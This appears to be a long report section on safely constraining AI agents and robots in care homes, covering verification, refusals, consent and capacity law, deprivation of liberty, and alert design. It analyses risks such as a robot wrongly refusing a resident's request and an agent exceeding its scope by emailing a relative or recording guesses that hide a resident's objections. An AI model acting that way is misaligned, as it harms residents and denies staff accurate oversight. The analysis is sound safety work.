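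Some constraints need exceptions. Quiet hours should not silence a fall alert, and a robot may have to open a bathroom door so a nurse can reach someone on the floor. The home should define these exceptions in advance, because an agent that could make up its own would be treating its constraints as preferences.

An agent can also apply a rule too broadly. Australia's aged care regulator, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, advises in *Ensuring first aid capabilities to manage choking risk in residential aged care* that an instruction not to resuscitate does not mean staff should withhold first aid from someone who is choking. An agent that interpreted the instruction as "do not call for emergency help" could cause a death while appearing to respect the resident's wishes.

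### Enforcing the limits

#### Integrity constraints

In a logic program, a developer can write a limit as an integrity constraint, a rule whose conditions must never all be true together. In the notation used by Han and Pereira, a rule for swallowing might be:

`← offer(Person, Item), swallowing_disorder(Person), not safe_texture(Item)`

The rule excludes any plan that would make all three conditions true. The space before the arrow is empty because the rule does not draw a conclusion.

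Because these programs treat unrecorded facts as false, this one will not offer Mrs Ellis custard that nobody has listed as safe, but it may offer her anything if nobody has recorded her swallowing disorder. A better constraint requires approval for each person and item:

`← offer(Person, Item), not cleared(Person, Item)`

Missing information now blocks the offer. The rule also covers drinks, as long as the software treats a drink as an item.

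Strict rules can have undesirable results too. In an example by Han and Pereira, software detects a likely burglar at night and can wake the residents, sound an alarm or call the police. If the residents are ill and asleep, a rule removes the option of waking them. Preferences then favour the alarm for a single unarmed intruder and the police if there is a weapon. But the rule against waking the residents still applies when the intruder is armed, which a developer might not have intended.

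#### A separate checker

A home can also place a checker between the agent and the equipment it controls, to allow or block each action the agent proposes. The checker does not need to work out what Mrs Ellis wants, so it can be much simpler than the agent and easier to inspect.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an industrial example in which researchers used a tool to monitor a gantry robot as it ran and check that it kept the required distance from a human operator. Distance is a convenient limit because sensors can measure it directly. But checking whether Mrs Ellis can safely swallow a snack requires information about who she is, which diet she is on and what the snack contains.

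The checker should get this information independently where possible. If it identifies her from the same chair sensor as the agent, both will make the same mistake when she changes seats. A wristband or a care worker's confirmation could help the checker catch the error.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system has a required property in every case the model allows, whereas testing covers particular cases. Webster, Dixon and colleagues applied it to Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015). The robot operated in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house fitted with more than 50 sensors.

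Care-O-bot made its high-level decisions using 31 if-then rules. One of them, for example, lowered the tray if it was raised and empty. The researchers translated the rules into a model that also included the house and its occupant. A program called a model checker then explored every possible sequence of events in the model, looking for one that violated any of four properties:

1. If the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
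2. If the person tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
3. If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked whether they want to watch together, it eventually goes over and asks.
4. At 5 pm, the robot comes to believe that medicine is due.

Each result depends on what the modelled person can do, so the team tried four versions. Three used a log of someone who lived in the house for about four and a half days. The figures below are for the first property:

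| Model of the person | States checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six possible choices, from noon to 9 pm | 302,160 | 10 seconds |
| Exact replay of 21 hours from the log | 114,501 | 8 seconds |
| 26 possible activities | 1.1 million | 107 seconds |
| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.5 million | 872 seconds |

The model checker found no errors in any version. This is stronger evidence than a few successful demonstrations, because it covers sequences that nobody thought to try. But Webster and colleagues assumed the sensors were completely accurate, and they describe the four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements.

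All four properties concern things the robot should eventually do or believe. The same method can also test constraints on what it must never do. For example, the home could check that the robot never offers Mrs Ellis an item it believes nobody has cleared for her. A proof would show that the rules prevent this, but the robot could still offer her unsafe food if it mistook her for her neighbour.

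The fourth property has a similar gap, because the robot could believe medicine was due even if the person never took it. The modelled person is also unusually cooperative in one respect, since she always agrees when the robot asks her to watch television with it.

A proof can also go out of date when someone adds a new behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that people can create new behaviours for Care-O-bot from existing ones, and that researchers developed support for verifying these too. If a care worker adds a routine for serving afternoon tea, the home should repeat the verification before using the routine.

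#### Testing in simulation

*Can you trust your robotic assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) combines formal verification with simulation and user evaluation, because a proof covers only the model. In a simulator, developers can test how the robot responds to hazards that would be unethical to create for a real resident. They can swap two residents' chairs, delete a diet entry or put thin coffee in a cup labelled "thickened", and then check whether the robot still serves the drink.

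Stricter limits take more tests to verify. If an agent passes n independent tests without breaking a constraint, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A home would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000. These figures apply only to situations like the simulated ones. If the simulation never includes an outdated care plan, the tests won't show what the agent does with one.

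### Refusing an order

A resident, relative or care worker may ask an agent to do something that breaks a constraint. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose a way for robots to refuse, based on the training of guide dogs to disobey unsafe commands. Their example is Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, who asks a robot to help him relax and fetch his bag. The robot would respond in five steps:

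1. Identify the global objectives, which always apply. Here they are residents' health and safety.
2. Identify the local objective, which is what Mohammed wants now. He wants to relax.
3. Recognise his plan. The robot offers chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke cigarettes from it.
4. Check for conflict. Smoking could worsen his breathing, and the home forbids it.
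5. Mediate. The robot declines, gives a reason and suggests gum, meditation or talking to a nurse.

The last step is the most useful for care homes, because a refusal can leave the original need unmet. If Mrs Ellis asks for a biscuit, the agent should tell her it can't bring one and ask a care worker to find her something suitable. It should also tell staff if she gets up to look for one. The agent can decline to fetch a biscuit because that limits only what the robot does, but blocking her path to the kitchen could be restraint.

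The weakest part is the inference about the bag. As Paster and colleagues acknowledge, the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants to use to relax. The robot can't tell from his insistence whether he wants a phone or cigarettes, since gum is a poor substitute for either. If it refuses, it may keep his own property from him because of a wrong guess. It could ask what he wants from the bag, or pass the request to a care worker, before treating the bag as forbidden.

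The proposal also assumes that Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, but given the choice, he might prefer to smoke. It doesn't specify which ethical limits should apply or how to handle several people with conflicting aims. These gaps matter because the term "global objectives" can be used to justify whatever is convenient for the home.

Explaining a refusal can break another constraint, such as privacy. If a neighbour asks the robot to take Mrs Ellis a cake, saying "She has a swallowing disorder" would explain why it can't but reveal her medical information. Saying "I need to check with staff first" is less informative but protects her privacy.

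Paster and colleagues suggest testing the idea in a simulation and then in a video game, with one participant playing the resident and another the robot. They would measure how quickly the pair resolve a request and how satisfied the "resident" is. A safety test would also need to count the unsafe requests the robot obeys and the harmless ones it refuses, because people can be satisfied with a refusal that is wrong.

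### Language models and authorised scope

Paster and colleagues also suggest that a language model could help the robot explain its actions. Using one to choose actions is riskier. A home could write "never offer Mrs Ellis a biscuit" in the model's instructions, but this only influences what the model generates. Software outside the model has to remove that action from the list of possible ones.

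The agent also needs an authorised scope, meaning the tasks it may perform and the data and equipment it may use. Suppose its job is to report Mrs Ellis's restlessness to staff, and it finds her daughter's email address in the care record. Emailing the daughter would go beyond that job, even if it seemed helpful, and could disclose information Mrs Ellis wanted to keep private. The home can prevent this by letting the agent send messages only to staff, instead of relying on it to interpret "report" correctly every time.

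The tests of language models in German and Australian homes described earlier provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because those models read notes but could not act on them. The tests do give a reason for caution about diets, since the Cologne model did worse on medical history than on daily life. A model that searches free text for swallowing restrictions should therefore send what it finds to a nurse, and the checker should use the list the nurse approves.

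Before giving a model control of any equipment, a home could ask the supplier how often the model proposes a forbidden action and how often the checker fails to block one. For illustration, if the model proposes a forbidden action in one decision out of 200 and the checker misses one in 100 of those, a forbidden action gets through once in 20,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss any of the model's mistakes. If all the mistakes come from an outdated care plan that the checker also uses, the checker will approve every one, and a forbidden action will get through once in 200 decisions.

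## Consent, mental capacity and the law

Every limit on an eldercare agent comes from someone's decision. For example, a clinician decides what Mrs Ellis can swallow, and a manager decides who may be told about her health. Mrs Ellis has the first claim to decide what happens to her. If dementia prevents her from making some of these decisions, other people must make them, taking her wishes into account.

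### Consent to being sensed and to being acted upon

A resident who agrees to a pressure pad in her chair accepts that staff will know when she gets up, but she has not agreed to a camera that scans her face for pain, or to a robot that brings her a drink whenever the pad registers movement. Sensing affects her privacy, and the harm may come much later, when somebody reads the record, while an intervention immediately affects her body, her room or how she spends her time. She could reasonably accept one and refuse the other. She might want a fall sensor but insist that a person responds to it, or enjoy a robot's company but not want it to store what she tells it.

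A single signature on admission to a care home cannot cover everything the agent does. Mrs Ellis may not understand what the agent does on the day she moves in. If she does, she can agree only to the functions that exist that day, and a later software update might add emotion recognition to a camera she accepted for detecting falls. She can also change her mind. If her daughter signs instead, the signature may have no legal effect, because a relative in England cannot consent for another adult without formal authority. The form also cannot give consent for a neighbour, visitor or care worker whom the microphone records.

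Residents can disagree even about how a robot should enter their bedrooms. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. One resident was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study in which caregivers and medical staff considered an older person who needs fall monitoring in the bathroom but asks a robot to stop filming. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted to respect the request. The caregivers thought they had a duty to keep watching. The developers responded with software that analyses joint movement and does not store the camera data. This is less intrusive, but it still keeps a camera running in the bathroom against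 the person's request.

Consent is only one of the grounds on which data-protection law allows a home to collect data. Under both the UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is hardly free if a resident would lose her place by refusing. A home may therefore do better to rely on another ground, such as the provision of health or social care, which can make the recording lawful if the home collects no more than it needs. That ground does not authorise the agent to do anything to her. UK law also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone using health data, which might include a decision not to send anyone to help her.

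### Capacity for one decision at one time

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has it. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- remember it for long enough to decide
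- use it or weigh it up
- communicate a decision, by speech or any other means

A decision that others think unwise does not prove a lack of capacity, and staff must take all practicable steps to help Mrs Ellis decide before treating her as unable to. She may be able to choose between two songs, or refuse both, but be unable to weigh up the risk of eating a biscuit, so an entry in the agent's database that reads "lacks capacity" is too crude. A useful entry would name the decision, the date and the person who assessed her.

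Capacity can also fluctuate within a day. Mrs Ellis may follow an explanation at 10 am and lose track of it by 4 pm. If the decision can wait, as it can for a new camera, staff should ask her in the morning. A decision about pain relief may be too urgent to wait, so staff may have to decide for her that afternoon and involve her again when she is clearer. The agent could record when she is usually most alert, but staff should treat this only as a clue to when to ask.

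#### Best-interests decisions

When Mrs Ellis lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests. The Act gives no formula for this. The decision-maker must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, involve her as far as possible, and take account of her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. They must also consult the people who care for her, where practicable, and consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose. The agent's table of expected losses can't replace this process, because whoever chose its numbers has already decided how much her wishes count.

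The Act protects a carer from liability for everyday care, without a formal meeting each time, if the carer has taken reasonable steps to check capacity and reasonably believes that the act is in the person's best interests. Parliament wrote this rule for people, and software probably could not hold a reasonable belief. If a nurse has approved music for Mrs Ellis's restless afternoons, the home can cite the nurse's reasoning. If the agent devises an intervention that nobody has considered, there may be no such belief to cite. This is a practical reason to let the agent choose only from a list that staff have approved for her.

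#### Advance statements and decisions

People can prepare for a loss of capacity. An advance statement sets out what someone wants, such as a vegetarian diet, a bath in the evening or no cameras. It is not binding in England, but anyone making a best-interests decision has to consider it. An advance decision is a refusal of specified medical treatment, and it binds doctors if it is valid and covers the situation. People can also make a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which lets them choose someone to make decisions for them once they lack the capacity to make their own.

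An agent can use these documents only if they are in its records in a usable form. "No machines in my bedroom", written in 2015 by a woman thinking of hospital equipment, may or may not cover a sensor under the mattress. Someone who knew her should interpret it before the home installs the sensor.

#### Refusal without capacity

A resident who lacks capacity can still refuse, for example by turning her head from a cup, pulling off a wristband or leaving the room when the music starts. Her refusal is not legally binding, but it is evidence of her present wishes and may also be evidence that the agent has inferred the wrong need.

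If a resident refuses an optional intervention, such as a song, the agent should stop. If she refuses something important, such as medicine, the agent should tell staff and not keep trying. Overcoming her resistance could amount to restraint, which the Act allows only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her and it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restricting her movement counts as restraint even if she doesn't resist, so a robot parked in front of her chair would need the same justification.

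### Earlier values and present wishes

The Act requires decision-makers to consider both past and present wishes but does not rank them. Suppose Mrs Ellis's neighbour, who has no trouble swallowing, was a vegetarian all her adult life because she thought it wrong to kill animals. She now has advanced dementia, does not remember being a vegetarian, and reaches happily for the sausages on the next plate. The agent could be certain of all these facts and still not know whether to offer her meat.

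The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have given priority to her earlier values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, which concern pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole. Eating sausages serves the neighbour's experiential interests. Refusing to eat animals was part of the life she chose, and Dworkin thought that such critical interests survive after a person has forgotten them. He also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. When someone can no longer do this, he thought, others can still respect her autonomy by following the decisions she made when she could.

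Dworkin's example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after getting dementia. He concluded that respecting her autonomy meant following the document, even though she was enjoying her life.

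Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the Margo who is alive now has interests of her own that policy should protect. People who write such instructions know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't revise their choices once they experience it. Dresser also doubted that most people live by the kind of overall plan Dworkin had in mind, since many take life as it comes. Her deeper objection was that if dementia changes someone's memory and character enough, it is unclear why the earlier person should have authority over the later one.

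Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, that is, think them right or important, even when they can't plan how to act on those values. On this view, staff should find out whether the neighbour still cares about animals. If she gets upset when someone mentions slaughter, vegetarianism is still one of her values, even though she doesn't connect it with the sausage.

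Dresser's argument is strongest where Margo could lose a life she enjoys. Much less is at stake at lunch, and the conflict may not be real. The neighbour reached for a plate, but that doesn't show she wanted meat. She may have wanted something hot, or whatever was nearest. Staff can offer her an appetising vegetarian meal first. If she eats it happily, she loses little and they have respected her convictions.

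If she still reaches for meat day after day, her relatives and staff have to make a best-interests decision and write it into her care plan. Until they do, the agent should not offer her meat, because it would be setting aside her principles based on a guess. It should not try to stop her from taking a sausage either, since that could restrain or distress her, but it can report what happened. A religious prohibition might justify more effort to keep meat out of reach than a mild preference would, so the record should include the reason for her diet.

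### Whom the agent serves

The neighbour's son might insist on the vegetarian diet, while a care worker wants her to eat whatever she will accept and the owner wants one menu for everyone. Each could claim that the agent should serve them. In England, their legal positions are different:

| Person | Authority over a resident's care |
|---|---|
| Resident | Makes every decision for which she has capacity |
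| Relative | Has a right to a hearing where practicable, but decides only as an attorney under a lasting power or a deputy appointed by the court |
| Staff | May give care in her best interests when she lacks capacity, within the Act's conditions |
| Owner | Chooses the home's equipment and staffing, but gains no power over her personal decisions by doing so |

This also limits who may set the losses in the agent's table, since an owner has no authority to decide how much a visit is worth to Mrs Ellis. The home can't offer unlimited care, and anyone making a best-interests decision can choose only among the available options. But if there are too few staff to answer the agent's calls, the home should record a shortage instead of adjusting the software until it stops calling. A monthly count of unanswered calls would show the shortage.

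#### A robot that takes residents to therapy

The study by Zhong and Schmiedel shows how people in a home might disagree about a simple job for a robot. The imagined robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session, walk with her to the room and hand her over. The researchers held interviews and two focus groups with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each task, interviewees chose the three most important values from 14 cards, and the researchers identified eight more values from what people said or added.

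Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy came well down the list, but that does not necessarily mean they considered it less important. Safety mattered throughout the robot's job, whereas autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused to go.

Every group agreed that the resident's decision should prevail over the benefit of the therapy. All the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One therapist said that staff normally try at least twice and judge from the resident's manner whether to continue, and doubted that a robot could recognise these cues. Two relatives wanted the robot to have some authority, which might make a hesitant resident comply without persuading her.

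The groups disagreed more about letting residents walk back alone. One caregiver said that some residents can't judge the danger and that their safety should come first. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff, who can step in if necessary. If no staff are free to come, though, a resident who may fall is left to walk alone.

Their proposal on health information is harder to apply to Mrs Ellis. Residents wanted their conversations with the robot to stay confidential, but caregivers made an exception for a resident's physical and mental condition. The researchers favour privacy and suggest that a robot that notices a resident is unwell should ask her permission to tell staff. If Mrs Ellis winces but says no because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, her pain could go untreated. A home should decide beforehand which signs the agent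 will always report, and tell residents before they confide in it.

The study's 23 participants came from one home and discussed one task, so it is better evidence of which conflicts arise than of how common they are. The paper reports no results for residents who could not take part in an interview.

#### The case for autonomy

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, list six values for a robot companion: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They define autonomy as choosing one's own goals and the means to them, and independence as being able to carry out those choices without help. A woman who can't stand unaided may therefore be highly dependent but still autonomous.

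Their argument starts from the fact that an older person is an adult. We let a 45-year-old take risks, form friendships that her family dislikes and make mistakes. We should treat an 85-year-old the same way unless we can show that something about her age makes her less able to run her own life, and stiff joints or ordinary forgetfulness are not enough to show that. Autonomy should therefore normally prevail when the six values conflict. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use it.

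Sorell and Draper accept that safety must come before autonomy when the harm is grave, because a dead person has no autonomy. They would have a robot refuse a user's order to drop her from a balcony, partly because it could not tell whether she was competent to make the request. But most risks are smaller, and people would have little autonomy left if every possible bruise justified interference. Sorell and Draper set the threshold for overriding a choice quite high, though they concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90.

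Another objection is that an older person's freedom to take risks should perhaps shrink as she comes to depend more on carers, who do the extra work when a risk goes badly. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded, and they put the burden of proof on the carers. This is easy for them to do because they consider only people with moderate physical disability and nearly complete mental function who live in their own homes. They acknowledge that the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence does not arise in these cases. It arises constantly in care homes, where a resident who falls may occupy the only two care workers on their floor.

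Their argument can therefore cover many of Mrs Ellis's decisions, though not all of them. Capacity is specific to each decision, so she may be as entitled as any other adult to refuse a walk or sit by herself. The later focus-group study by the same two researchers, which Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, found support for putting autonomy first except where safety was at risk. In a care home, that exception could apply to almost every decision, because almost anything a frail person does carries some risk. Staff should have to name the harm and say how likely it is before the agent treats safety as decisive.

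### Deprivation of liberty in England

If Mrs Ellis lives behind a locked door under constant supervision, the home may be depriving her of her liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows this only with legal safeguards. For adults in care homes and hospitals in England and Wales, these are the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS), under which the home applies to the local authority for an assessment and authorisation.

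From 2014, courts applied an "acid test" from the Cheshire West case. A person who lacked capacity to consent to the arrangements was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, whether or not she seemed happy. *AGNI and the end of the acid test*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that applications in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 a year later and about 300,000 in 2022–23, with a backlog of more than 120,000.

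The Supreme Court unanimously overruled Cheshire West on 2 June 2026, in a reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland that lawyers call AGNI. The official guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff to weigh several factors, none of which is decisive. These include the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff impose them, their purpose, how normal the arrangements are, whether the person objects, and how far the person's situation differs from being held in a prison cell.

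The ruling also changed the meaning of consent for this one purpose. A person without capacity under the 2005 Act can now validly consent to confinement if she has a basic understanding of her situation and can show that she accepts it. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a summary by barristers, reports that the Court considered locking a care home's doors to stop residents who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street a fairly limited restriction. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about a person's attitude.

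Solicitors Journal gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door, calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. She was deprived of her liberty under the old test, but may not be now. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their concern is reasonable because authorisation brings an outside assessment and a representative, but under the old system these often came late. In Wales, councils completed only 37% of standard assessments within the deadline in the year to March 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *Care delays left people unlawfully deprived of their liberty in Wales*.

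#### How courts have applied the ruling

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) notes that most later decisions depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts. Two of them involved monitoring technology. AR, a 25-year-old man with autism and a learning disability, lived with CCTV, locked doors and constant one-to-one supervision. Mondaq's *An Important Decision Post AGNI* explains that the judge found no deprivation of liberty because AR would need such supervision anywhere, it was for his own good, and he could treat the place as his home. Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes the same outcome for 18-year-old twins whose restrictions included movement sensors to detect seizures.

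These rulings suggest that sensors alone will rarely amount to a deprivation of liberty. They provide weaker guidance about an agent that acts on sensor readings, or about an older person who used to come and go freely and now finds the door locked.

Judges have differed over how much understanding valid consent requires. According to Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026), the court said it would not have found valid consent from BM, a 16-year-old who was clearly content, because he did not sufficiently understand the restrictions. Another judge accepted that a 15-year-old boy who liked his residential school could validly consent, although staff physically restrained him every nine or ten days. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) warns that this case risks confusing consent to confinement with consent to restraint. The same distinction applies to eldercare. Mrs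 Ellis may accept living in the home without consenting to her care and treatment, as Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026* notes, let alone to everything an agent does.

#### What an agent might hide

Any objection now points towards a deprivation of liberty, so the agent's records could become evidence. The government's guidance lists attempts to leave and physical rejection of care among the signs of objection, and says that compliance does not automatically mean consent. A resident may comply because of sedating medication, fear of the consequences or a wish not to be a burden. That wish can extend to machines, as one of the Swiss residents said they did not want to burden the robot too much.

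Suppose Mrs Ellis tries the front door at 4 pm on four days out of five. If the agent records "restless, probably bored", it replaces possible evidence of an objection with a guess. It should record that she tried the door and tell staff. The attempts may not be objections. Staff may conclude that she was looking for the toilet, and in the twins' case the court declined to treat challenging behaviour as an objection to the placement. But a person should make that judgement, not the agent. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports a recent hearing in which the judge said that a woman who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed was the very example of someone to whom the state owes safeguards.

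A successful intervention can also hide an objection. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the Supreme Court said that compliance may carry less weight if a person is taking sedatives that can suppress objections. No court appears to have considered an agent that starts music whenever a resident approaches the door, but the same reasoning could apply. If the music distracts Mrs Ellis every afternoon, an assessor may find that she seems content and never tries to leave. The home should therefore record what she did before each intervention and show the record to the assessor.

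Other protections remain when Article 5 does not apply, including the right to private life, care reviews and independent advocacy. The judge in AR's case said these protections had to be meaningful. The government planned further guidance for autumn 2026 and had announced no new legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*. In the meantime, a home should refer a doubtful case to the local authority.

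### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to homes in Cologne or Salamanca but not in England, although a British supplier has to comply if it sells its system in the EU. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age or disability, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, and that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a robot for older people that forces them into activities and seriously harms their mental health.

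An honest mistake, such as playing music to someone in pain, probably falls outside this ban. A companion that used a resident's loneliness to sell her an expensive subscription could fall within it if the financial harm was significant. Cases between these are harder to judge, such as a robot that coaxes confused residents back to their chairs all day to keep the corridor quiet.

The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace only for its staff, so if a camera in Mrs Ellis's room labels both her and her care worker as "sad", the ban may protect only the worker. Software that detects pain falls outside the definition of emotion recognition, because the Act treats pain as a physical state. A supplier's duties could therefore depend on whether its camera reports "pain" or "distress", though both labels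 may come from the same grimace.

Using emotion recognition on residents is generally lawful but counts as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. A home that buys a system before these requirements apply should write them into its contract.

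Anyone who operates an emotion-recognition system has a separate duty to inform the people exposed to it. Mrs Ellis may forget the notice within minutes, so it will protect her mainly by alerting her daughter and others who can object for her.

### Restraints, alarms and cameras in the United States

In the United States, federal rules cover nursing homes that take part in Medicaid or in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. These rules give residents the right to be free from physical or chemical restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that are not required to treat a medical symptom. If a restraint is necessary, the home must use the least restrictive option for the shortest time and keep reassessing whether it is needed. States regulate assisted living separately.

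A sensor can count as a restraint without touching anyone. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services tells its inspectors to consider whether position-change alarms, which sound when a resident moves, act as restraints. These alarms include chair and bed pads, floor mats, clips on clothing and infrared beams. A resident may stay still for fear of setting one off, and the agency also warns of lost dignity, disturbed sleep and incontinence. Door and lift alarms meant to prevent unsafe wandering are not classed as position-change alarms.

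Mrs Ellis's chair pad would deserve the same scrutiny in an American home. The pad alerts a care worker silently, but Mrs Ellis may still learn not to get up if someone hurries in and tells her to sit down each time she rises. The home should check whether she moves less after it installs the pad, and whether staff help her walk when she wants to.

Federal rules protect residents' privacy, and several states regulate cameras that residents or families put in a room. Illinois, for example, requires the consent of the resident and any roommate. If a doctor finds that the resident can't understand the monitoring, certain other people may consent for her, but not if she has objected. They must first ask her, with a staff member present, and explain that she can decline. Her refusal therefore counts even if she lacks capacity, and a home could sensibly adopt the same rule for an agent's sensors.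 But the law was written for cameras that families install, so it doesn't settle what the home may put in her room.

### When the software is a medical device

Whether an agent counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. In Britain and the EU, software generally qualifies if its purpose is to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, or to do something similar for an injury or disability. The American definition also centres on intended use. As a rough guide:

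| Stated purpose | Likely to be a medical device? |
|---|---|
| Play music or suggest an activity for enjoyment | No |
| Tell staff that a resident has left her chair | Usually not, unless the supplier makes a medical claim |
| Estimate pain from the face to guide treatment | Yes |
| Monitor breathing to detect a worsening illness | Yes |

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale. The United States exempts some software that advises health professionals, but only if the professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or patterns in sensor signals, so an agent that detects pain with a camera would not qualify.

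The same product can be used for both wellbeing and medical purposes. If a supplier sells an agent for "wellbeing" and a home starts using its restlessness score to decide who gets painkillers, the home is relying on the software for a medical purpose that nobody has assessed. Before buying, the home should ask the supplier to state the intended purpose in writing, and compare it with each thing the staff expect the agent to do.

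## Handing over to staff and what trials in care homes have found

Suppose the agent follows its loss table at 3:10 pm and calls a care worker to Mrs Ellis. The worker is two rooms away, helping another resident dress. Her phone buzzes, and she has a few seconds to decide, from only a line or two of text, whether to leave him.

### Observations and conclusions in an alert

The agent could send "Mrs Ellis is bored" or "Mrs Ellis, lounge. Stood up three times since 2:50 pm. Ate half her lunch. Cause unknown."

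A worker who reads that Mrs Ellis is bored will probably bring her a magazine. If Mrs Ellis takes it, the message seems to have been right, and nobody asks about her hip. The longer message leaves the cause open and, unlike "bored", gives the worker facts to compare with what she knows. She may remember that lunch was cold. She can also catch a sensor error if she knows that Mrs Ellis has been in the garden since 2:30 pm, since someone else must be in the chair.

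The drawback is that a tired worker, or one on her first shift, has to interpret the observation herself. The agent could help by listing what to check, starting with whatever would do most harm if she missed it: pain, then needing the toilet, then boredom. It should also include any limit that applies, such as Mrs Ellis's diet. This argument is based on how people reason, and the trials described below did not compare the two kinds of message.

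A scheme that put about 800 AI-powered lamps in 79 care homes in north-west England provides some support for sending staff evidence. When a lamp detects a fall, it asks the resident whether she is okay. If she calls for help or does not answer, it sends staff a message with a picture of where and how she fell. In Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, the medical director of the local NHS board says that this information led homes to change residents' surroundings. An alert that said only "fall" would not have been enough for that. But a resident with dementia may say she is fine while lying on a broken hip, so a reassuring answer should not cancel the message.

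### Setting urgency and choosing who receives the alert

It would be a mistake to rank alerts by how confident the agent is. What matters is how much harm each minute of delay is likely to do:

expected harm per minute = sum over all needs of P(need) × harm per minute if that need is present

Suppose there is a 5% chance that one resident is on the floor, which does 10 points of harm a minute, and a 90% chance that another is bored, which does 0.1 points a minute. The expected harm is 0.5 points a minute for the possible fall and 0.09 for the boredom, so the possible fall should come first, even though it is probably a false alarm.

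Some findings can wait for a planned conversation. The system in the Dorset trial, described in the Local Government Association's *Dorset Council*, separates direct alerts, such as those for coughing or movement, from "behavioural insights", such as a resident sleeping less than usual. Another system, for older people in their own homes, sent a nurse one alert a day when someone's behaviour had changed by more than 20% from the previous two weeks. According to *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology*, nurses, informal carers and, where possible, the older person chose the thresholds together. A daily alert suits a gradual change in sleep, but the system also used daily alerts for falls, where a wait of several hours could be dangerous.

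If the agent alerts everyone on the floor, each worker may assume a colleague will respond. It is safer to alert one named person and let the others see whether she has accepted.

### When nobody comes

Many alerts may go unanswered. *Establishing the impact of Vitalerter in six County Durham Care Homes* (Payne and Kane, 2023) evaluated a bed-frame sensor designed to warn staff up to three or four minutes before a resident gets up. Over 12 weeks it sent 5,854 alerts, and staff never marked 1,220 of them (21%) as done. Someone may have helped the resident and forgotten to press the button, but the software cannot distinguish that from an alert nobody answered.

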